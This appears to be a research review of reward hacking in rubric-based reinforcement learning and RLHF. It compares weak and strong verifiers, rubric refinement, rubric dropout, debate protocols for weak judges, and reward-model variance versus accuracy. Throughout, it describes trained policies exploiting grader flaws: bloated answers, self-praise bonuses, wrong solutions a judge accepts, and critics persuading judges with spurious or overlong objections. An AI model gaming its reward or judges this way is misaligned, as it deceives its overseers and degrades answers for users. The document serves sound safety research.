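In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI changed the verifier and held the rubrics fixed. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on medical and science questions. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, as the verifier, and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a much stronger open-weight model. All other settings were the same, including a KL penalty of 0.01.

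Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as a reference panel for evaluation only. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92% of the criteria in both domains.

Every 25 training steps, the team identified the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not at the previous check. They then calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

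| New credits that the panel rejected | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of what the policy seemed to have learned from the weak verifier was wrong according to the panel. Using larger policies didn't help. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, though these policies received higher rewards from the panel.

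Part of the rise may come from the verifier's random mistakes, which make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows, even if the policy isn't exploiting them any more than before. But random mistakes alone wouldn't explain why the panel's reward leveled off and then slipped while the weak verifier's reward kept rising.

The panel isn't always right either. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts, using a score that gives passes and fails equal weight. Panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong verifier 80, and the weak verifier 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Some of the strong verifier's rejected credits may therefore have been correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a gap of only four to six points on existing answers led to such different training runs: mistakes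 in applying a rubric merely add noise when the answers are fixed, but during training any systematic mistake becomes an incentive.

On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the effect of more training on scores depends on the verifier's quality.

| HealthBench score | Step 0 | Step 50 | Step 200 | Step 350 | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier | 0.214 | 0.245 | 0.293 | 0.285 | 0.277 |
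| Strong verifier | 0.214 | 0.245 | 0.303 | 0.319 | 0.316 |
| Gain from the strong verifier | 0 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.039 |

The strong verifier gave no higher score than the weak one at step 50 but a score 0.039 higher at step 450, so verifier quality and further training are complements. Between steps 200 and 450, training lowered the score with the weak verifier and raised it with the strong one, so no rescaling of the score would remove this interaction. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with learned reward models. However, each setting had only one training run.

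Stopping the weak run at its peak would have avoided a loss of 0.015 points, about 39% of the final gap. (The paper reports that this run lost 25% of its gain after the peak, but its scores give 19%.) The developer couldn't have used the weak verifier's rewards to decide when to stop, because they kept rising until near the end of training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a usable signal by having the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measuring how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. In all four runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward.

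### Mistakes that a better rubric could prevent

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at why the verifiers wrongly credited criteria in 53,447 cases. GPT-5.4 described each mistake in a sentence, and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano sorted the descriptions by type. In 36% of cases, the verifier gave full credit for meeting only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something that the answer implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

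The most common mistakes, 33% of the total, were on criteria that combined two requirements when the answer met only one. A developer could split such criteria without switching to a better verifier. Splitting them would probably help the weak verifier more, because that verifier makes more of these mistakes, so clearer criteria and a better verifier are probably substitutes. The study didn't test this.

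Yu and colleagues, at Huawei, go further by having a program check as many criteria as possible. For example, if the answer to a question about an image should include a particular time, a language model extracts the time from the answer being graded, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model never sees the correct time, so it can't copy it. A language model still grades the criteria that need judgment.

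On 15 vision-language benchmarks, models trained with this method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than models rewarded only for checkable final answers, depending on the training data. The comparison changes the protocol and the grader together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Some grader flaws persist however good the rubric is. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, held the rubrics fixed and biased the grader to give a 0.5 bonus to answers with an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training. Training without the added bias raised its score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

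A flaw like this matters only if the policy learns to exploit it. In two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset, the policy never did, probably because the rewarded feature was too rare in its answers. It learned to exploit the bonus sooner when the feature tended to occur in answers that were good anyway.

### What the rubric leaves out

A better verifier also can't enforce criteria that the rubric doesn't contain. Mahmoud and colleagues had the frontier panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier with those of the starting model. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Excluding ties, the figures are 86.3% and 82.2%.

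The judges without the rubric also rated answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% went to criteria about correctness or things to avoid. After training, answers met 43% of the first kind of criteria, up from 28%, and 50% of the second kind, down from 52%. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could be wrong or bloated.

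The judges without the rubric weren't neutral, though, because they were told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This may have exaggerated their preference for the starting model, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it, since the trained policy also made more incorrect claims.

The incomplete rubric seems to have limited overall quality, because both policies ended below their starting level even with a strong verifier. But quality didn't depend on the rubric alone, since the stronger verifier reduced the decline from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

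Knowing whether better rubrics and better verifiers are complements would require two more cells.

| Change in overall quality, medicine | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rubrics | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Better rubrics | not tested | not tested |

The existing results are consistent with better rubrics and a stronger verifier being either complements or substitutes. Suppose better rubrics with the strong verifier raised quality by 0.5. If better rubrics with the weak verifier gave −2.0, the interaction would be 0.5 + 0.95 + 2.0 − 2.26 = +1.19, making the two improvements complements. If they gave −0.2, the interaction would be −0.61, making them substitutes.

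A richer elicitation protocol and a stronger verifier might be complements if the new criteria concern correctness, because a verifier needs medical knowledge to check "contains no medically incorrect statements" but only needs to read the response to check "mentions a blood test." Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for undesirable content as a next step.

### Crossing rubric quality with the grader

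*C2* (2026), the closest study to the missing experiment, measures how well graders judge but not what policies learn from them. It tested two language models as verifiers on 300 pairs of answers, using model-generated rubrics that GPT-5 had sorted into high and low quality.

| Accuracy at picking the better answer | Tulu3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Low-quality rubric | 39.6% | 49.3% |
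| High-quality rubric | 58.5% | 74.7% |

A good rubric added about 8 points for the weaker verifier and 14 for the stronger one, an interaction of about 5.5 points. This suggests that rubric quality and verifier strength are complements, but with 300 examples per cell, the standard error of the interaction could be just as large. GPT-5 also rated rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so the "high" and "low" labels already reflect the right answer. Most clearly, both verifiers did worse with a bad rubric than with no rubric.

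*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared six judges on exam questions and argues that small models grade much like large ones when given a rubric. Without one, the judge has to work out the answer itself, so its ability matters more. This would make rubrics and judge ability substitutes. However, only six questions lacked scoring guidance, and judges can agree and still be wrong.

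Both results may be right, but for different kinds of rubric. Like the specific criterion about salt, an exam rubric that contains the answer key removes most of the verifier's need for knowledge. A rubric for open-ended answers often leaves the verifier to decide whether an explanation is sound, so a better verifier can benefit more from it.

More detail can also make grading worse. *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, describes a study where attorneys ranked answers by quality almost perfectly when they compared pairs, but barely at all when they scored each answer with a rubric. A GPT-5.4 grader also matched the attorneys' ranking better when it compared pairs. *JudgmentBench* (2026) suggests that people find it easier to compare two things than to give one an absolute score, but that a rubric can still guide the comparison. *SoK* also reports that agreement fell when language models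 added detail to human-written rubrics.

### Better rubrics with the same verifier

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) improved the rubrics and held the verifier fixed. It argues that training depends mostly on whether the reward distinguishes excellent answers from good ones.

Their theory assumes that the true rewards of the starting model's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy rewards have the same distribution but may rank the outputs wrongly. Ranking errors then don't change the ideal policy's KL divergence. The policy's average true reward weights each output by e^(u/λ), where u is the output's proxy reward and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. With λ = 1, the tenth of outputs with the highest proxy rewards carries 15% of the weight. With λ = 0.1, it carries 63%, and the lowest tenth carries less than 0.01%. The proxy's accuracy on the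 outputs it scores highest therefore matters more when the KL penalty is weaker.

To write a rubric that can tell the best answers apart, GPT-4.1 first drafts one from the prompt alone. It then reads two strong answers and adds criteria for the differences between them. Each later round compares the two answers from a pool that score highest under the revised rubric. For one medical prompt, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

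Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with each set of rubrics, always using GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, with other strong models added for diversity. The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained. The last column shows how often the rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1 on which of two Qwen3-8B answers was better.

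| Rubric | Win rate, health | HealthBench | Accuracy on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% |
| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% |
| Refined with four diverse great pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% |

The accuracy figures count ties as errors, so an accuracy of 40% isn't worse than guessing. On weaker answers, accuracy rose much less, from 66.2% to 69.8%. In longer runs, policies trained with the first rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained with the most refined rubrics kept their gains much longer. In finance, the win rate rose from 37.2% to 49.6%.

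GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which may have favored the refined rubrics. HealthBench uses physicians' criteria, so its smaller gains are better evidence.

A better rubric can therefore help a lot without a better verifier, at least when the verifier is a moderately capable model. The gain of 0.051 on HealthBench here can't be combined with the 0.039 that Mahmoud and colleagues got from a better verifier, because the two studies used different policies, prompts and rubrics.

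### The same rubric, used differently

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the rubric wording and the verifier fixed and changed only how training used the criteria. At each step, their method omits a random subset of a prompt's criteria from the reward. It omits the same criteria for every answer to that prompt, so the answers' rewards stay comparable.

A fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed target. If "well organized" earns credit at every step, the policy can learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the question. Suppose two answers each lead a third by 3 points, one because of a single criterion with weight 3 and the other because of three criteria with weight 1. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both leads average 1.5 points, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for the first lead and about 0.87 for the second. The extra noise should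 slow the policy's progress toward tricks that satisfy one criterion. Yang and colleagues treat this explanation as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, supplied the gold scores on separate benchmarks. Sonnet costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so a developer might want a cheaper remedy than a better verifier. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

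| Gold score | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. In the medical run it added only 0.3 points at the peak and about 2 later on, and in the science run it added 2.3 at the peak and 7.0 later on. A developer who could stop at the peak would gain little from dropout, so dropout and well-timed stopping are substitutes. But Yang and colleagues used the expensive judge to find the peaks, and a developer with only the cheap one wouldn't know where they were.

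The amount of dropout matters. In medicine, the score late in training was 0.5 points lower with 60% of criteria dropped than with the full rubric, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a prompt's answers led to an even lower score, 27.0.

Overlapping criteria also weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, that reward disappears only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50% and further improved gold scores in both fields and at every model size.

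This result doesn't show whether dropout would still help with a strong verifier. Dropout could substitute for one, since it targets shortcuts that a better verifier might reject anyway. It also can't penalize false claims if no criterion covers them.

### Does debate help weak judges more?

Rubrics break a judgment into smaller questions, while debate gives the judge arguments from models that may know more than it does. Whether debate helps weak judges more than strong ones depends on the judge's ability to check the arguments, and the results so far are mixed.

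*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarizes two studies of debate from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters had read a passage that the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues found smaller or no gains when the judge had all the information but was weaker than the debaters. Debate may therefore have helped in the first study mainly by passing on evidence, which wouldn't help a judge that already has the evidence but can't evaluate it.

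Later work often varied only the protocol or only the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) noted that earlier studies had not explicitly compared different judges, and found that judges did better in debates as their general ability rose. That result doesn't show whether debate helps some judges more than others. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) compared several protocols but always used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so it can't show this either.

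Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for its own answer and nobody replies. In their version of debate, a critic says whether it agrees with the answer and why. The judge then decides whether the answer is correct, using a score that weights correct and incorrect answers equally.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
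|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 |

The small gains in the second and third rows are not statistically significant, and the gain in the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. On code, the strongest judge gained the most, which suggests that debate and judge ability are complements. But that judge also judged the strongest debaters, so the experiment doesn't isolate the judge's contribution.

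Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. A weaker judge is easier for the critic to outperform, which would make a richer protocol and a stronger judge substitutes, but it is also less able to check the critic's claims, which would make them complements. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

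A judge could also defer to the critic without checking its claims. If the critic is right 80% of the time, deferring raises the accuracy of a judge that is right 60% of the time alone by 20 points and lowers the accuracy of one that is right 85% of the time by 5 points. Deferring would therefore help weak judges most, but it is dangerous in training, where the critic can learn to persuade the judge instead of being right.

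Another protocol did help weak judges more. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreements step by step and try to reach a consensus, which the judge then checks. Compared with ordinary debate, this improved results for the weakest judge by 6.3% on average but worsened them for the two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The paper suggests that weak judges find a consensus easier to verify, while strong judges learn from the models' conflict.

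Which protocol is better depends on the judge, so rescaling the outcome measure would not remove this interaction. The result comes from one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so it needs replication. Consensus also offers little protection if both models make the same mistake.

These experiments tested judges on outputs from models that had not been trained to fool them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as a frozen judge. In the baseline, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In debate, the same policy also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results.

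The baseline policy soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with training on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. But the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solutions. Slower training may therefore explain some of the delay in reward hacking, though it wouldn't explain the higher peak.

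When the team weakened the judge further, the policy exploited it sooner, but adding another round of debate, in which the solver answers the critic, compensated for this. Whether more debate and a stronger judge are substitutes depends on how much the extra round would help the stronger judge. In another experiment, with prompts that encouraged misaligned behavior, weakening the judge led to very rapid hacking in the baseline but not with debate. This is some evidence that debate helps weak judges more.

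Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no measurable difference in a test of judges that involved no training. Rebuttals may matter more in training, where the critic has an incentive to mislead and the solver can correct the critic.

Debate also gave the policy a new way to exploit the judge. In early runs, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every prompt, because the judge favored long arguments. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, but also stopped the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but critics learned to win with spurious objections.

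## Why does a more accurate reward model sometimes train a worse policy?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the right order. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. These gaps don't matter for best-of-n, which just picks the highest-scoring answer. But in PPO and similar methods, the gaps affect how much the policy changes, so a reward model that ranks answers well can still train a policy badly.

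In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives the policy's own answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers sampled independently from the policy.

### Two reward models with the same ranking

Suppose the policy almost always gives one of three answers to the bread question, and very rarely writes gibberish.

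| Answer | Probability | First model's score | Second model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blames dead yeast and explains the test | 33.3% | 1 | 1.00 |
| Blames dead yeast only | 33.3% | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Lists twelve causes, one false | 33.3% | 0 | 0.96 |
| Gibberish | 0.1% | −1 | −1 |
| Reward variance | | 0.17 | 0.004 |

Both reward models rank all four answers correctly, with scores that span the whole range from −1 to 1. The second model uses nearly all of that range to separate gibberish from the other answers, which hardly helps a policy that almost never writes gibberish.

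In the simplest policy, each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and the answer's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. Training raises an answer's logit at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is its score minus the policy's average score. For the best answer, that rate is 0.333 × (1 − 0.499) = 0.167 with the first model and 0.333 × (1 − 0.978) = 0.007 with the second. If the first model's scores are also the gold rewards, training with the first model initially raises the gold reward about 25 times as fast as training with the second.

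Razin and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers any model that generates text token by token in the usual way, including real language models, which don't have one logit per answer. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. When the variance is low, the gradient is small and grows slowly, so training can't quickly leave the flat region. For policies that do have one logit per answer, their Theorem 2 shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores a single good answer much higher than everything else.

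Multiplying all the scores by 25 may not fix this. Developers estimate the gradient from a few sampled answers, and Razin and colleagues warn that the noise in these estimates may swamp a weak signal and would grow along with the scores. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the pattern.

### A perfect ranking that trains slowly

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with ranked answers. They used 80% of it to train reward models and the rest to train policies. An open reward model called ArmoRM supplied the gold rewards, and the policy was Pythia-2.8B after supervised fine-tuning.

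They trained five reward models that differed in how many of their training comparisons used the policy's own answers instead of UltraFeedback's. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between gold rewards without changing their order. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they trained the policy for six passes over the prompts with RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO that compares each answer's score with the average score of other answers to the same prompt.

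| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, gaps shrunk | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The shrunken gold reward ranked every pair correctly but improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes, training on one proxy even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. But the proxies' gains leveled off sooner, and training on a proxy for long enough can lower the gold reward.

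After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation shouldn't be generalized, because there were few reward models and the researchers built one of them to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rose together, so only the two perfectly accurate rewards separate the effects of variance and accuracy.

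An average of reward variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. This is probably because the gain depends on the covariance between the proxy and gold rewards, which is the rate at which the ideal policy's gold reward changes as the KL penalty weakens. The covariance equals the correlation between the two rewards times both standard deviations. Accuracy roughly reflects the correlation, and reward variance is the square of the proxy's standard deviation.

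Because these factors multiply, accuracy and variance are complements. If the gold reward has a standard deviation of 1, raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 0.10 to the rate when the proxy's standard deviation is 0.5 and 0.16 when it is 0.8. The difference, +0.06, is the interaction. High variance isn't useful by itself, because random noise in the proxy's scores raises their variance without changing their covariance with the gold reward.

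### Errors that help

A proxy can also train a better policy than the gold reward does in a second way. Suppose a policy writes a bad answer 60% of the time, a mediocre one 39% and an excellent one 1%, with gold rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.205. By the same rule as before, training on the gold reward raises the mediocre answer's logit at a rate of 0.39 × 0.295 = 0.115 and the excellent answer's at 0.01 × 0.795 = 0.008. The policy therefore shifts toward the mediocre answer, and the excellent one becomes even rarer relative to it.

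A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0 avoids this, because training then lowers the mediocre answer's logit and raises the excellent one's. The policy improves more slowly at first but doesn't get stuck. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved that, in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients, a policy can stall near mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time. They also found that partial credit for partly correct answers can hurt when the policy is much more likely to produce them than fully correct ones.

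The helpful proxy in this example has lower reward variance than the gold reward (0.01 versus 0.07). So variance may be a better predictor of how quickly a policy starts improving than of how good it eventually becomes.

Other errors are harmless, such as a wrong score for an answer the policy almost never writes, or for a poor answer that still scores below the policy's average. Ordinary accuracy counts these the same as errors that mislead training. Shang and colleagues designed versions of accuracy that account for how harmful each error is. These usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, although the correlation was sometimes weak.

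### One reward model, different policies

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to answers that explain the yeast test and 0 to all others. If a policy explains the test 20% of the time, the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A second policy that explains it 0.1% of the time has a variance of about 0.001, so it learns very slowly at first. It would learn faster from a reward model that rewards another good feature it already produces fairly often.

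Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies with each of four public reward models, whose scores on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy test, ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. Which one raised the gold reward most depended on the policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy, and the reward it assigned rose the most during training. But because it was inaccurate, the gold reward didn't rise correspondingly.

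### The accuracy paradox

In an earlier study, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues concluded more generally that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Their reward models used Longformer, a network designed for long texts, and separately judged relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied accuracy by training the reward models for different numbers of steps.

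| Task | Accuracy of the training reward models | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

For every task and policy size, the best result came from a reward model of moderate accuracy.

Reward variance only partly explains why a more accurate reward model sometimes trains a worse policy. With the smallest policy, the reward model that trained best gave scores that varied more than the most accurate model's on relevance and completeness, but less on factuality. The scores were also measured over the course of training, when the policies had already diverged, whereas the theory concerns variance under the starting policy.

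The setup could also explain the result. The judges were themselves reward models, hardly more accurate than the best ones used in training. They misjudged between 22% and 30% of test cases, so a policy could lose points for good responses.

Chen and colleagues also picked the best result from a grid of reward models and training steps. If ten reward models were equally good and the results were noisy, the most accurate would come first only a tenth of the time. So a moderately accurate model would probably win even if accuracy made little difference. The more accurate models had also usually trained for longer, so overfitting could explain their results, as Chen and colleagues suggest. The study is decent evidence that a few more points of accuracy don't guarantee a better policy, but weak evidence that moderate accuracy is best.

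### Do benchmark scores predict the results?

*RewardBench 2* is a harder successor to RewardBench. A reward model taking it mostly has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared 113 reward models' scores on it with how well each model chose the best of 16 answers on seven other benchmarks. The correlation was 0.87, so RewardBench 2 is a good guide for best-of-n selection.

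They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. The two columns below cover different tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Starting point of the reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
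| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Replacing the first reward model with the third raises the best-of-16 result by 8.4 points but lowers the PPO result by 5.7. Because these effects have opposite signs, rescaling the results could not remove the interaction between reward model and optimizer.

Accuracy mattered for PPO at the low end, where reward models scoring 6, 22 and 42 on the benchmark produced policies scoring 38.0, 54.2 and 56.4. But among reward models that matched the policy in both starting point and training prompts, the nine that scored between 50 and 69 all produced policies scoring between 59.5 and 60.7. Ivison and colleagues saw a similar plateau in 2024, when even a 70-billion-parameter reward model barely changed the trained policy.

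The highest-scoring reward models seem to have given poor results because they didn't match the policy. They started from Llama Instruct, which was trained from the same base model as Tulu but is a different model. Reward models that started from Tulu but trained only on a different set of prompts also did worse, at 57.0 and 58.5. Changing the KL penalty didn't close the gap for the mismatched models. Either low reward variance or errors that the policy learned to exploit could explain the gap. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model. That seems sensible, though they tested only one policy.

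A benchmark close to the intended use can better predict how well the trained policy performs. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, using GRPO. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on the paper's own cultural awareness benchmark explained over 60%. For models meant to follow individual users' preferences, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks, and the best had rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results.

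Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can also lead to opposite outcomes. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-8B policy separately with two judges that explain their verdicts, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2. The policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B. Reward rose steadily with both judges, so slow training can't explain the difference.

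Lai and colleagues think RRM-32B was often right for the wrong reasons. For example, when a user's presentation has gone badly, a judge might correctly choose the more sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained on that judgment would learn to write bullet points. On RewardBench 2, the stated reason didn't match a reference explanation for 37% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 20% of Qwen3-14B's. But Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the references and checked the matches, and a judge's stated reason may not be what drove its verdict. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same family as the policy, so a better fit between them may account for some of the difference.

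### Refitting the reward model as the policy changes

A reward model that suits the policy at the start of training may stop suiting it later, because training changes what the policy writes and makes its answers more alike. One remedy is to keep adjusting the reward model during training.

R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), does this without new labels. It gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes while processing an answer. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as preference data. It then trains the scoring layer and a small added module on these pairs, with an extra loss term that widens the score gaps among answers to the same prompt. The rest of the reward model stays fixed, which limits the computation needed.

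With a LLaMA3-8B policy and RLOO, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 28.4% to 34.5%. Giving the ordinary reward model more training on UltraFeedback's preference labels raised it only to 30.5%. Fitting the reward model better to the policy therefore seems to have helped more here than more training on preference labels, although R2M also adds new parameters.

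Huang and colleagues removed each part of the loss in turn and also tested a version whose added module stayed untrained. These comparisons include all four cells needed to estimate an interaction.

| Length-corrected win rate | Without the gap-widening term | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Without preference pairs | 24.4% | 31.5% |
| With preference pairs | 32.3% | 34.5% |

The preference pairs and the wider gaps are substitutes, probably because either one can train the new module to use the hidden states. Their interaction is 34.5 − 32.3 − 31.5 + 24.4 = −4.9 points, and it remains negative, at about −44 points, when converted to Elo. Widening the gaps adds only 2.2 points once the preference pairs are in place, so higher reward variance accounts for at most a modest part of R2M's benefit.

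Accuracy on UltraFeedback's test set also rose, from 72.3% for the original reward model to 78.6% after R2M. This is surprising because R2M builds its preference pairs from the reward model's own scores. Accuracy could still improve if most of those scores are right and the hidden states help correct the rest. But if the reward model prefers the confident list of twelve causes, R2M would treat that preference as correct and widen the gap, and only new judgments from outside could correct the mistake.

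Iterated RLHF collects those judgments. The simulation described earlier, from *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models with 70 and 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, a gold model labeled pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts.

Reward models trained only on the latest round's pairs held up much better in round four than in round one, even though they had no more data. At KL divergences above about 200 nats, the gold reward fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth. Fresh comparisons therefore help even when their number stays the same. Pooling the data from all rounds worked better still. A fixed-size sample mixed from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest data alone, so pooling seems to help mainly by providing more comparisons.

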